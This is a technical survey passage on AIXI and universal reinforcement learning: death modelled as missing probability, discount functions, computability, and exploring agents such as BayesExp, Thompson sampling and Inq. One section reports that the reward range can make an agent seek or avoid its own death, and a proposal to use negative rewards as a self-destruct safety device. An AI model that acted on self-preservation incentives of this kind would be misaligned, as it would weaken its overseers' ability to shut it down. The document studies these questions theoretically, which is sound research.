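### When the agent's actions affect its survival

Step 3 of the derivation requires T to be independent of the rewards. That independence fails if the agent can damage itself, or if its percepts contain a warning, such as a falling battery gauge.

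Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example called the perilous environment. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Without discounting, an agent that always takes action 2 expects a total of 2, while one that always takes action 1 earns an unlimited total. No discount function can express this danger, because it gives a cycle the same weight whichever action the agent takes. If the environment left out the danger and the discount had to account for it, action 2 would look twice as good as action 1 in every cycle.

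The environment must therefore include the possibility that the interaction ends. AIXI's class of environments allows this because it contains semimeasures, whose probabilities may sum to less than one. In the perilous environment, the probabilities of the percepts after action 2 sum to 1/2, and the missing half is the chance that no percept arrives.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define the probability of death in this way:

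L_ν(h_t a_t) = 1 − Σ_e ν(e | h_t a_t).

A policy chooses an action after each percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. Martin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a more familiar model of death, in which a special percept with a reward of 0 receives all the missing probability and repeats forever once it has occurred. The probabilities then add up to one, and every policy keeps the same value because the added terms are all zero. An agent that uses semimeasures thus treats death as a state with a reward of 0, although nobody specified that reward.

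### How the reward range changes the wish to survive

The reward after death is fixed at zero, so it matters how the other rewards compare with zero. Adding a constant c to every reward normally doesn't change how policies rank, because it adds the same amount to the value of each one. If the agent can die, however, it receives the extra c only while it is alive. A positive c therefore favours policies that keep the agent alive longer, and a negative c favours policies that lead it to die sooner.

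We can calculate this for the perilous environment with the weights γ_t = 2^(−t), which Wyeth and Hutter use.

| Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 2 | Value of always taking action 1 | Value of always taking action 2 | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 2 |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | −0.33 | 2 |

The difference between the two rewards is the same in every row, but the agent goes from avoiding the danger to seeking it.

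Martin and colleagues prove two results for an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death if some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The first result covers only certain death. In the third row, no reward is negative, but the agent still accepts a 50 per cent risk in every cycle because the safe action earns nothing.

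They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous and that its designers would have to give it a relatively safe way to destroy itself. The agent also loses this incentive if the designer models death as an explicit state and shifts that state's reward along with the others.

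### Survival makes the agent believe it is safe

AIXI has no access to its true risk of death, so it uses the missing probability in its mixture ξ instead. Suppose the true environment has a 5 per cent risk of death in every cycle, and compare it with a safe environment that gives the same percepts in the same proportions but never ends. Each cycle the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment against the safe one by 0.95. If the odds start even, they favour the safe environment by about 169 to 1 after 100 cycles.

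Martin and colleagues prove that these odds can never move back towards the risky environment. Only the agent's death could raise them, and the agent learns nothing after it dies. If the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying goes to zero as the history continues, whatever the true risk is. Most agents with a 5 per cent risk die long before the estimate gets close to zero, but the survivors become more and more confident that they are safe.

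The agent with the quadratic discount learned from its survival in the same way. This is reasonable on average, since agents with a low risk survive longer, but it misleads an agent that has survived a high risk by luck.

The estimate goes to zero only for the actions the agent takes. In another example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its observations fit equally well with an environment where the jump is deadly and an otherwise identical one where it is safe, and the relative odds of the two stay the same. AIXI therefore becomes certain that it will go on living while remaining uncertain whether it would survive a jump.

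### Where the lifetime and the reference machine meet

The missing probability in ξ comes from programs that stop producing percepts, and the weights of these programs depend on the reference machine. We can use the mixing lemma to show that changing the machine can have exactly the same effect as changing the discount.

Let ρ be an environment that gives every percept the same probability as ξ up to cycle 1,000 and then ends. The blend

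ξ′ = 0.99 · ρ + 0.01 · ξ

is a universal mixture, so some universal machine produces it. Up to cycle 1,000, ξ′ and ξ assign the same probabilities. After that, ξ′ gives every run of percepts 0.01 times the probability that ξ gives it. An agent that uses ξ′ therefore values every policy as if it used ξ and had a discount whose weights fell to a hundredth after cycle 1,000. The new machine needs only about seven extra bits to run the old machine's programs.

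Mixing in environments that end at other cycles can produce other discounts. The factor that multiplies the weights can't reach zero, because ξ must keep a positive weight, but it can be arbitrarily small. A designer who chooses a discount without fixing the reference machine therefore hasn't fixed the agent's time preference.

If the agent reaches cycle 1,001, it learns that ρ is false, but it can't learn this about an environment that ends only after an action it never takes. Since death has the same value as zero reward forever, the dogmatic prior could replace hell with death and still keep the agent following the same policy.

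### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. AIXI's class contains semimeasures for the technical reason that no algorithm can identify all the programs that will stop making predictions. A program may stop simply because it has nothing more to predict, while the agent carries on.

Wyeth's informal essay, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, calls the idea of death "a little forced". Histories tend to end after percepts that have a short description, and many of these percepts have nothing to do with danger. AIXI could also expect its hardware to be destroyed without expecting its percepts to end. For example, it might predict blank observations and actions that no longer have an effect.

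On the alternative reading, the missing probability is probability that the agent doesn't know how to assign. The semimeasure then represents a set of ordinary probability distributions, each of which divides the missing probability differently among the possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter compare policies using the Choquet integral, a generalised expectation that here equals the lowest expected reward over all distributions in the set.

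If rewards are non-negative and can be 0, assuming the worst possible continuation for the missing probability provably gives the same value as treating it as death. The worst continuation is then a reward of 0 forever, and the agent also assigns death a value of 0. The two readings therefore lead to the same behaviour when rewards lie in the usual range from 0 to 1.

The two readings lead to different choices in the perilous environment, where the lowest reward is 1. If the missing probability means ignorance, the worst continuation after action 2 is a reward of 1 in every later cycle. With the weights 2^(−t), always taking action 2 is then worth 2/3 + 2/3, or about 1.33, while action 1 is still worth 1, so the agent now prefers action 2. Adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change this preference, because the worst continuation shifts by the same amount. Reading the missing probability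 as ignorance thus removes the odd dependence on the reward range, but it makes the agent reckless if the interaction really can end.

Wyeth and Hutter also note that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. One alternative is Solomonoff's normalisation, which gives the missing probability to the programs that still make predictions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) reports a case where this helps. An adversary chooses every second bit of a sequence, and each bit in between copies the one before it. The universal distribution can fail to learn the copying rule, but the normalised version always learns it. This gives the ignorance reading some support, though only for prediction and only on sequences that no program can compute. A normalised agent also could not represent its own death as missing probability, so its environments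 would need an explicit death state.

### Rewards that count only if the agent lives forever

Hutter's original formula for AIXI gives no credit for rewards in a future that breaks off early. With a discount and no last cycle, it becomes the iterative value:

V(h_t) = (1/Γ_t) · lim_{m→∞} Σ (γ_t r_t + … + γ_m r_m) · ν(e_t … e_m | h_t a_t … a_m),

where the sum runs over all percepts from cycle t to cycle m. The agent then values only the futures in which it survives forever. The recursive value, which the discounted rule for AIXI uses, also counts the rewards before a break:

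W(h_t) = (1/Γ_t) · Σ_{k ≥ t} Σ γ_k r_k · ν(e_t … e_k | h_t a_t … a_k).

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) illustrates the difference between the iterative and recursive values with two actions. One gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward ε and no reward after that, but the environment continues forever. An agent that uses the recursive value takes the reward of 1, while one that uses the iterative value takes ε, because the iterative formula assigns the first action a value of 0.

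The choice of formula also affects how hard it is to compute the agent's actions. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks problems by difficulty, including some that no program can solve. A program can compute the answer to any problem in Δ₁, the lowest level. For problems in Δ₂, a program can revise its answer until it is correct, but it can't detect when that has happened. The same procedure works for Δ₃ if the program has an oracle for the halting problem, which gives the correct answer to whether any given program stops. Δ₄ requires a still stronger oracle. Leike and Hutter want an ideal agent to be in Δ₂, since ordinary computers can't approximate anything higher.

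In the upper bounds for AIXI with a finite lifetime, the lifetime m is an input, because the best policy for any single m is a finite table that some program could store.

| Value function | Time preference | Exactly optimal policy | Policy within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Finite lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| Iterative | Discount | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| Recursive | Finite lifetime | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
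| Recursive | Discount | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |

An exactly optimal policy is one level higher than a nearly optimal one because the agent has to detect exact ties between actions. With the iterative value, a discount adds another level. Each time m increases, the value may rise because of new rewards or fall because some histories have ended, so no finite stage of the calculation gives a lower bound. With the recursive value, each cycle adds a nonnegative amount that later cycles can't cancel, so a program can approach the total from below.

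The extra level is a real difficulty on some reference machines. Leike and Hutter use a blend like the dogmatic prior to construct a machine on which no nearly optimal policy for the discounted, iterative AIXI is in Δ₂. After a certain signal, one action gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 as long as each search in an endless series succeeds, but the environment ends if one fails. To choose well, the agent would need to know whether all the searches succeed. Leike and Hutter prove this only for specially built machines, but they also prove that AIXI is not computable on any universal machine.

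If the environment's probabilities always add up to one, the two value functions agree. The extra level thus comes from the missing probability and how the iterative formula handles it, not from an endless life alone. The journal version, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017), calls the recursive value "arguably the correct one" and uses it throughout, so it no longer needs separate results for finite lifetimes and discounts.

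## Whether the discount still matters in the long run

The choice of discount would matter less if its effects faded as the agent aged. Hutter examined one version of this idea in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, asking whether discounting and plain averaging eventually give a fixed sequence of rewards the same value.

### The two measures

Let the rewards r_1, r_2, r_3 and so on lie between 0 and 1. The average value looks back over the agent's whole life:

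U_m = (r_1 + … + r_m)/m.

The discounted value looks ahead from cycle k:

V_k = (γ_k r_k + γ_{k+1} r_{k+1} + …)/Γ_k.

Hutter's main theorem is that U_m as m grows and V_k as k grows have the same limit, if both limits exist and the discount weights never increase.

The theorem places no other condition on the rewards or on the environment that produces them. Earlier comparisons mostly covered ergodic Markov decision processes, and they kept the agent at cycle 1 while γ approached 1. Hutter instead keeps the discount fixed and increases the agent's age. He wanted a result for general environments because the real world isn't ergodic. Losing an arm, for example, is irreversible.

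### Why the limits agree

The proof rewrites the discounted value in terms of averages. Let δ_j = γ_j − γ_{j+1} be the drop in weight after cycle j. Each weight is the sum of all the drops from its own cycle onwards, so

V_k = (1/Γ_k) · Σ_{j ≥ k} δ_j · (r_k + … + r_j).

If we read the discount as a belief about an unknown lifetime, δ_j is proportional to the probability that cycle j is the last, and the formula averages the total reward over all possible lifetimes. The total reward from cycle k to cycle j is j · U_j − (k − 1) · U_{k−1}, so V_k depends on the rewards only through the averages U_j.

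Now suppose that from some cycle onwards every average is within ε of a number α. For every later k,

|V_k − α| ≤ (1 + 2c_k) · ε, where c_k = k · γ_k/Γ_k.

Here c_k is the agent's age divided by its quasi-horizon. Under the quadratic discount, c_k is always below 1, so once the averages are within 0.01 of α, the discounted value is within 0.03 of α. Under a geometric discount with γ = 0.99, c_k is 10 at age 1,000, and the same 0.01 gives a bound of 0.21. At age 10,000 the bound is 2.01, which gives no information because the values lie between 0 and 1.

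Hutter also does the reverse, writing the average reward from cycle k to cycle m as a weighted combination of V_k, …, V_m, with a correction for the rewards after m. The correction stays bounded if the quasi-horizon never exceeds a fixed multiple of the age.

Together, these two formulas give the theorem:

1. Suppose there are arbitrarily late cycles at which the quasi-horizon is at least as long as the agent's age. Then c_k is at most 1 at those cycles, and V_k comes as close as we like to the limit of the averages. Since V_k has a limit, it must be the same one.
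2. Otherwise, the quasi-horizon is shorter than the age from some cycle onwards. The reverse formula then applies, and the averages must approach the limit of V_k.

### Discounts that rise and fall

The weights must never increase, because otherwise the discount can single out the good cycles or the bad ones. In Hutter's simplest counterexample, odd cycles give a reward of 1 but have zero weight, and even cycles give 0. The average reward is 1/2, but the discounted value is always 0.

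Smoothly changing weights don't prevent this. Hutter considers γ_k = (2 + cos(π√(2k)))/k², whose waves become longer and longer, and a reward sequence whose runs of 0s coincide with the crests. The average tends to 1/2, while the discounted value tends to about 0.34. (The paper gives 0.18, but that figure belongs to weights with a 1 in place of the 2.)

Hutter's universal discount, γ_t = 2^(−K(t)), also rises and falls, and the equality fails for it. Let the reward be 1 in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 in all others. The average reward tends to 0. Turning a program for i into a program for 2^i takes at most b extra bits, where b is a constant that depends on the reference machine, so cycle 2^i has at least 2^(−b) times the weight of cycle i. Summing over every i from k onwards shows that the powers of two always have at least 2^(−b) of the remaining weight, so V_k never falls below 2^(−b).

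### When the limits exist

The average reward and the discounted value can each fail to converge. Suppose the rewards come in alternating runs of 1s and 0s of similar length. The average converges only if the runs become short compared with the agent's age, and the discounted value converges only if they become short compared with its horizon. Which condition is stricter depends on how fast the horizon grows.

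| Discount | Age divided by quasi-horizon, in the long run | If the average has a limit, does the discounted value? | If the discounted value has a limit, does the average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Grows without limit | Not always | Yes |
| Quadratic | Tends to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Power, k^(−1−ε) | Tends to ε | Yes | Yes |
| Near-harmonic | Tends to 0 | Yes | Not always |

If the quasi-horizon grows at least in proportion to age, the discounted value converges whenever the average reward does. If it grows at most in proportion to age, the average reward converges whenever the discounted value does. Power discounts meet both conditions, so either limit exists exactly when the other does.

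Hutter proves that neither condition can be relaxed. For every non-increasing discount that violates one of them, he constructs rewards for which one limit exists and the other doesn't. With γ = 0.9, for instance, more than half of the remaining weight always lies in the next seven cycles. Suppose the rewards are 1 in bursts of seven cycles starting at cycles 100, 10,000, 1,000,000 and so on, and 0 otherwise. The average reward then tends to 0, but V_k has no limit, because it rises above 0.52 at the start of every burst and falls close to 0 afterwards.

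The near-harmonic discount, with weights 1/(k · ln² k), fails in the opposite way, because V_k can converge when the average does not. Let the nth run of 1s start at about cycle e^(n²) and last until the cycle number has doubled. The first four runs start at about cycles 3, 55, 8,100 and 8.9 million. The nth run holds at most 1/n² of the weight remaining when it starts, so V_k tends to 0. But the average climbs to about 1/2 by the end of each run and falls almost to 0 before the next.

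### Three sequences of rewards

Hutter illustrates the possibilities with three simple sequences. The discounted values in the table are those for late cycles.

| Rewards | Average | Geometric | Quadratic | Near-harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | Alternates between 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | Swings between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
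| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | Swings between 0 and 1 | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

In the alternating sequence, a geometric discount always gives extra weight to the reward that comes next. With γ = 0.9, the value is 0.526 before a 1 and 0.474 before a 0, at any age. With γ = 0.99, they are 0.5025 and 0.4975, so the difference is smaller but never disappears.

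The second sequence is 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, ... Its runs grow without limit, but each is a smaller fraction of the agent's life so far than the one before, so the average tends to 1/2. At the start of a long run, an agent with γ = 0.9 gives little weight to anything after that run. Its value is about 0.005 at the start of the run of fifty 0s and about 0.995 at the start of the next run, of fifty-one 1s. With γ = 0.99, the values become this extreme when the runs are about ten times as long. Under the quadratic discount, the run of fifty 0s has less than 4 per cent of the remaining weight, and the values at the start of the same two runs are about 0.49 and 0.51.

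The third sequence is the one with doubling runs, where the better first action kept changing as the lifetime grew. Under the quadratic discount, half of the weight remaining at the start of any run lies in that run, a quarter in the next and an eighth in the one after. The value is therefore 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + ... = 2/3 at the start of a run of 1s, and 1/3 at the start of a run of 0s.

The average swings between nearly the same two numbers as the discounted value, but at opposite times. When a run of sixteen 1s begins in cycle 16, the average so far is 1/3 and the discounted value is 2/3. With the near-harmonic discount, the value slowly settles at 1/2 because the horizon grows to cover more and more runs. A single run still holds about 9 per cent of the remaining weight at cycle 2^10, and its share doesn't fall to 1 per cent until about cycle 2^99.

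### What the discount still decides

The theorem compares two measures of a given stream of rewards. An agent's discount also helps determine which stream it gets, but the theorem does not cover this effect.

Suppose an agent knows its environment and must make one irrevocable choice. Option A gives a reward of 1 per cycle for ten cycles and 0.5 per cycle after that. Option B gives no reward for ten cycles and 0.6 per cycle after that.

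| Discount | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 0.826 | 0.209 | A |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 0.505 | 0.594 | B |
| Quadratic, choosing at age 1 | 0.955 | 0.055 | A |
| Quadratic, choosing at age 1,000 | 0.505 | 0.594 | B |

For each option, the average and the discounted value have the same limit, 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, whatever the discount. But the agents maximise the value at the moment of choice, not these limits, and some of them give up 0.1 in every later cycle to get more reward in the first ten. In the simulations by Lamont and colleagues, raising γ from 0.4 to 0.6 multiplied the agent's average reward by about 40.

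Neither the long-run average nor the limit of the discounted value depends on any finite number of early cycles. Two equal limits are therefore no evidence that an agent ever made up for its early losses. In the waiting example, both limits are 0 for every policy, so they don't distinguish an agent that acts from one that never does.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that when an agent has to learn its environment, the discount can affect whether any policy reaches the best achievable value on average over time.

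### The case for the quadratic discount

Hutter ends his paper by recommending γ_k = 1/k², which behaves almost exactly like 1/(k(k+1)). He argues that power discounts mark the boundary between the two existence conditions, and that they make the agent steadily more farsighted without an artificial time scale. The agent also keeps to its plans, which it wouldn't do if a designer raised γ as the agent aged. Hutter's earlier paper, *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, adds that 1/k² meets a condition under which agents can learn to do well in ergodic Markov decision processes, whereas a geometric discount does not.

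The boundary has some practical value because a designer will probably judge an agent by its average reward, while the agent maximises discounted reward. Under a power discount, the two measures at least agree on whether a reward stream has a long-run value and what that value is. Under a geometric discount, the discounted value may swing wildly while the average stays steady at 1/2, and under a near-harmonic discount the reverse may happen.

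But every power discount has this property, not only the quadratic one, whether the agent looks about k cycles ahead at age k or a thousand times as far. Any non-increasing discount also has it if its quasi-horizon stays between two fixed multiples of the agent's age. One example is a step function that Hutter uses for another purpose, whose weight stays constant from one power of two to the next and then drops to a quarter of its value. Its quasi-horizon is always between about half the agent's age and twice its age.

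The quadratic discount also does badly if the agent has to choose between A and B at age 1, because the first ten cycles then hold 91 per cent of the weight. Hutter similarly objected in 2003 that a horizon proportional to age limits the agent's foresight from the start.

A designer could avoid this by making the agent start out as if it were already old, with the weights

γ_k = 1/((k + s)(k + s + 1)).

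The remaining weight is Γ_k = 1/(k + s) and the quasi-horizon is k + s + 1, so the ratio of age to quasi-horizon still tends to 1 for every s. With s = 999, the agent takes option B at cycle 1, as the original agent does at age 1,000. Every value of s passes Hutter's long-run tests equally well, but somebody still has to choose this time scale. Setting s to 0 removes the extra parameter but puts half of the total weight on the first cycle.

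## Exploring agents that learn whatever the machine, and the discounts they need

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to find out which streams of reward it could get, and its discount limits how well it can do this.

The usual test of whether an agent learns to act well is asymptotic optimality. Let μ be the true environment, and let d_t be the gap in cycle t between the best achievable value and the value of the agent's own policy, both measured from the history the agent has actually produced. There are three main versions:

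- Strong: d_t tends to 0 with probability one.
- Weak: the average (d_1 + … + d_t)/t tends to 0 with probability one.
- In mean: the expected value of d_t tends to 0.

The agent must meet the condition in every environment in the class. A weakly optimal agent may make serious mistakes forever, provided the share of its time they take up shrinks to zero. An agent that is optimal in mean may also make serious mistakes forever, provided they become less and less likely. None of the definitions contains prior weights, so the standard is the same for every reference machine.

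### Why AIXI stops exploring

In 2010, Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. He published a further version of the result in 2013. Leike's proof uses an environment μ with two actions. Staying gives a reward of 1/2. Exploring starts a detour that gives no reward and then returns the agent to where it was. A detour that starts in cycle t lasts long enough that the rewards after it carry at most 1/t of the remaining discount weight. With γ = 0.9, the detour lasts 44 cycles at t = 100 and 88 at t = 10,000.

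1. Suppose AIXI takes the detour infinitely often. At the start of each detour, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t.
2. AIXI learns the value of its own policy, so the value it expects at the start of late detours must also tend to zero.
3. But μ is deterministic and fits the whole history, so its weight never falls below its prior weight w(μ). Staying would earn 1/2 per cycle in μ, so the best expected value is always at least w(μ)/2.
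4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so AIXI takes only finitely many detours.

Let ν be an environment that matches μ until AIXI's last detour ends and then gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent explores. AIXI sees the same percepts in ν as in μ, so it keeps staying and receives 1/2 per cycle when it could receive 1. The gap is 1/2 in every later cycle, which rules out all three versions of optimality. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

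The reference machine affects when AIXI stops starting detours, but not whether it stops. If μ has a 20-bit program, the expected value never falls below 2^(−21). Therefore, once AIXI predicts its own rewards accurately, it can't start a detour after about cycle two million. On a machine where the program is ten bits longer, the limit is about cycle two billion.

The discount must be computable, because a program for μ has to compute how long each detour lasts. The proof therefore doesn't cover Hutter's universal discount, whose horizon grows faster than every computable function.

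Bayesian agents can still act optimally according to their own beliefs. For example, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that some agents that also predict their own actions choose close to best responses to their subjective beliefs. This is a weaker guarantee than asymptotic optimality, because beliefs about actions the agent never tries may stay wrong.

### What deterministic policies cannot do

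Orseau's theorem concerns Bayesian agents, but Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any policy could be asymptotically optimal in the class of deterministic computable environments. They proved that for a computable discount, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.

1. Take an environment in which staying pays 1/2 and exploring pays 0. If a policy explores throughout a stretch that carries a quarter of the remaining weight, its value at the start of the stretch is at most 3/8, when 1/2 was available. A strongly optimal policy can do this only finitely often.
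2. Let T be a cycle after the last such stretch. Define a second environment that is the same until T. After T, one unbroken stretch of exploring of this length unlocks a reward of 1 for every later cycle of exploring.
3. The policy never unlocks the reward, so its value is at most 1/2. Exploring all the time is worth at least 3/4.

With γ = 0.9, the stretch is only three cycles long. The policy can explore for one or two cycles at a time, any number of times, and still never find the reward. In general, an asymptotically optimal agent must explore for a whole effective horizon infinitely often.

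For the quadratic discount, Lattimore and Hutter rule out weak optimality too. Half of the weight remaining at cycle t lies between t and 2t, so the agent may have to explore for as long as it has already lived. Suppose exploring gives a reward of 1/4, while not exploring gives 1/2. Each exploration of this length then lowers the average value up to cycle 2t by at least 1/64, however large t is. A weakly optimal policy can therefore explore for this long only finitely often, but in some environments a larger reward comes only after one more such exploration. Leike cites a later, more general theorem by Lattimore that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal unless the effective horizon becomes a vanishing fraction of the agent's age.

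Under any discount, a computable deterministic policy also fails in a much simpler environment, which runs the policy's own program and gives a reward of 1 only if the agent takes a different action from the program's. The policy never gets any reward, although a reward of 1 is available in every cycle. A deterministic agent that is weakly optimal therefore can't be computable.

### Exploring in bursts

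Lattimore and Hutter found a weakly optimal policy for geometric discounts. Their agent goes through a list of all deterministic computable environments and plans with the first one that fits its history. In each cycle t, it also has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of about ln t cycles in which it picks its actions by coin flips.

The true environment has a finite position in the list, and the history permanently rules out any environment it contradicts, so the agent changes its model only finitely often. If its final model made it act badly in more than a vanishing share of cycles, infinitely many bursts would start in such cycles. Under a geometric discount, acting optimally for some fixed number h of cycles would expose the model's error. Late bursts last longer than h cycles. With two possible actions, the coin flips in each of these bursts produce the right h actions with probability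 2^(−h). One burst would eventually produce them and contradict the final model, which is impossible.

In its first million cycles, the agent starts about 14 of these bursts on average and spends only about 100 cycles exploring. The argument requires h to stay fixed, though Lattimore and Hutter expect it to extend to horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of the agent's age. They note that if we replace the discount with Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward, all their impossibility results still hold, but this positive result does not.

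They also suspected that AIXI would become weakly optimal if it explored in a similar way. Lattimore later proved this for BayesExp, an agent that chooses its explorations by how much it expects to learn. Information gain measures how far the weights of the environments move between an earlier history h and a later history h′:

IG = Σ_ν w(ν | h′) · log₂( w(ν | h′) / w(ν | h) ).

In the toy example with L and R, the first reward reveals the true environment. The expected gain is 1 bit if the two are equally likely, and 0.32 bits at odds of 16 to 1.

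BayesExp uses a threshold ε_t that slowly falls to zero. It computes the most information it could expect to gain within the horizon that carries all but a fraction ε_t of the remaining weight. If this exceeds ε_t, it follows the most informative policy for that whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one action as AIXI would and checks again.

Leike states that, for any countable class of environments, including stochastic ones, BayesExp is weakly optimal if the horizon never shrinks and the horizon divided by ε_t grows more slowly than t. A rough count explains the second condition. The total information an agent can expect to gain is at most the entropy of its prior. If the entropy is E bits and each exploration is expected to bring more than ε_t bits, the agent can explore only about E/ε_t times before cycle t. The total time spent exploring is this number times the horizon, and it has to be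 a vanishing share of t.

A designer can choose a suitable threshold whenever the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. This condition holds for geometric discounts but not for the quadratic one. In general, no ordinary program can approximate BayesExp, but Leike constructs a weakly optimal variant that such a program can approximate.

### Sampling an environment and acting as if it were true

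Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between treatments, explores without calculating information gain. In Leike's version, the agent draws an environment at random according to the current weights, follows that environment's best policy for a whole horizon, and then draws again.

He proves that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in every environment in its class, with no condition on how fast the horizon grows. To see why, sort the environments by what happens when the agent acts on them:

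- Some have a best policy that also does well in the true environment. Drawing one of these does no harm.
- Some make the agent expect too much. When it acts on them, it earns less than predicted, so they lose weight.
- Some make it expect too little. Acting on them may never expose the error, but they lose weight when the agent draws a better environment and earns more than they predicted.

The true environment always has some weight, so the agent keeps drawing good policies often enough to expose the false environments. This reasoning works for deterministic environments. For random ones, where a low reward may just be bad luck, Leike uses a different proof based on the distance between predicted and actual probabilities.

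Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, because an agent that samples a bad environment follows a bad policy for a whole horizon. In Leike's counterexample, the agent infinitely often sets out on a worthless trip and goes one step further than it should. At γ = 0.9, its value falls short of the optimal value by at least 0.045 each time.

The agent can also explore far more than is worthwhile. Suppose there are 101 levers. The first pays 0.99, one of the other 100 pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 100 cycles, a Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first lever every time and loses 1 unit of reward compared with an agent that knows the best lever. A Thompson sampling agent tries the other levers until it finds the best one, and loses about 50 units even if it samples a new environment from its posterior after every pull.

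Peter Sunehag and Hutter used another method, optimism, in which the agent plans with the most rewarding environment it hasn't yet ruled out. Leike lists optimism as a further way to achieve asymptotic optimality.

### How randomness makes strong optimality possible

Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no policy is strongly optimal assumes that a long exploration makes the policy's value drop. A randomised policy can avoid the drop, because a policy's value is an average over what it might do next. Suppose an agent can find a reward only by exploring for three consecutive cycles, and it explores in each cycle t with probability t^(−1/3), using a fresh random draw each time. The probability that it explores for three cycles in a row starting at cycle t is about 1/t. These probabilities sum to infinity, so the agent is certain to explore for three cycles in a row infinitely often. But by cycle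 1,000,000 it explores in only about one cycle in a hundred, and this share keeps falling. Even in the middle of an exploration, the agent will probably stop in the next cycle, so its value stays close to the optimal value.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, turned this advantage into an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers expeditions of every length m, each of which is the most informative plan for m cycles. In every cycle, it may start a new expedition or take the next step of one that it could have begun up to m − 1 cycles ago. The probability of taking any particular one of these steps is

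min { 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · (expected information gain of the whole expedition) },

where η is a positive constant. Otherwise Inq acts as AIXI would. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than one. It also makes long expeditions rare, because Inq has to choose each step separately. For m = 3 the limit is 1/36 per step, so the probability of completing a given expedition by these choices is at most 1 in 46,656.

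The proof again relies on the finite entropy of the prior, which Cohen and colleagues ensure with weights that fall slightly faster than 2^(−K). The agent can learn only a finite amount, so the expected information gain from expeditions of each length tends to zero, and so does the total probability of exploring. When the agent would learn nothing from even the most informative plan for m cycles, the mixture must correctly predict the results of every plan of that length. Inq then chooses well for the next m cycles.

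This is enough only if some fixed m covers nearly all the remaining discount weight at every age, so the horizon must be bounded. A geometric discount meets this condition. If the horizon grew, Inq would need accurate predictions over longer and longer periods, and it might never catch up. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspected that no agent with an unbounded horizon could be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but left the question open.

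They also tested an approximate version of Inq with γ = 0.99 in small simulated grids, where the agent had to find a cell that dispensed rewards. On a 10 × 10 grid, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. On a 20 × 20 grid, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling, which acted randomly whenever it drew an environment whose dispenser lay beyond its planning range. Exploring such a grid only means visiting new cells, so the test gives little evidence of how Inq would do in harder environments.

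The positive and negative results are consistent once we distinguish deterministic from randomised policies. The table assumes a computable discount and the class of all computable environments.

| Effective horizon | Example | Deterministic policies | Randomised policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Geometric | Weak, but not strong | Strong (Inq) |
| Grows more slowly than age | e^(−√t)/√t | Weak (BayesExp), but not strong | In mean (Thompson sampling) |
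| Grows at least in proportion to age | Quadratic, near-harmonic | Neither weak nor strong | In mean (Thompson sampling) |

Optimality in mean is possible in the last row because it allows long explorations if they become improbable. In each cycle t, an agent could start a burst of exploration with probability 1/(t · ln t) and continue until its age had doubled. It would do so infinitely often, but the probability of being in a burst at any given time would tend to zero. Each burst would still lower the average value over the agent's life, so the agent would not be weakly optimal. Leike left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal.

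### The machine still determines how long learning takes

Inq's guarantee holds for every prior that has finite entropy and gives the true environment μ a positive weight w(μ), and the guarantees for BayesExp and Thompson sampling don't depend on the exact weights either. Changing the reference machine therefore doesn't change what these agents achieve in the limit, but it can greatly change how long they take. Cohen and colleagues' bound on Inq's total exploration contains the factor 1/w(μ), which is multiplied by at least 2^c if the program for μ is c bits longer.

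We can calculate the delay for the earlier example with the dogmatic prior and two levers, where AIXI never tries the better lever. We assume that the right lever gives reward 1 in every environment that ξ averages, so one pull reveals whether the punishing environment is the true one. We also assume that BayesExp uses the threshold ε_t = 1/√t, which suits a geometric discount.

| | Dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1 | Dogmatic prior with ε = 0.000001 |
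|---|---|---|
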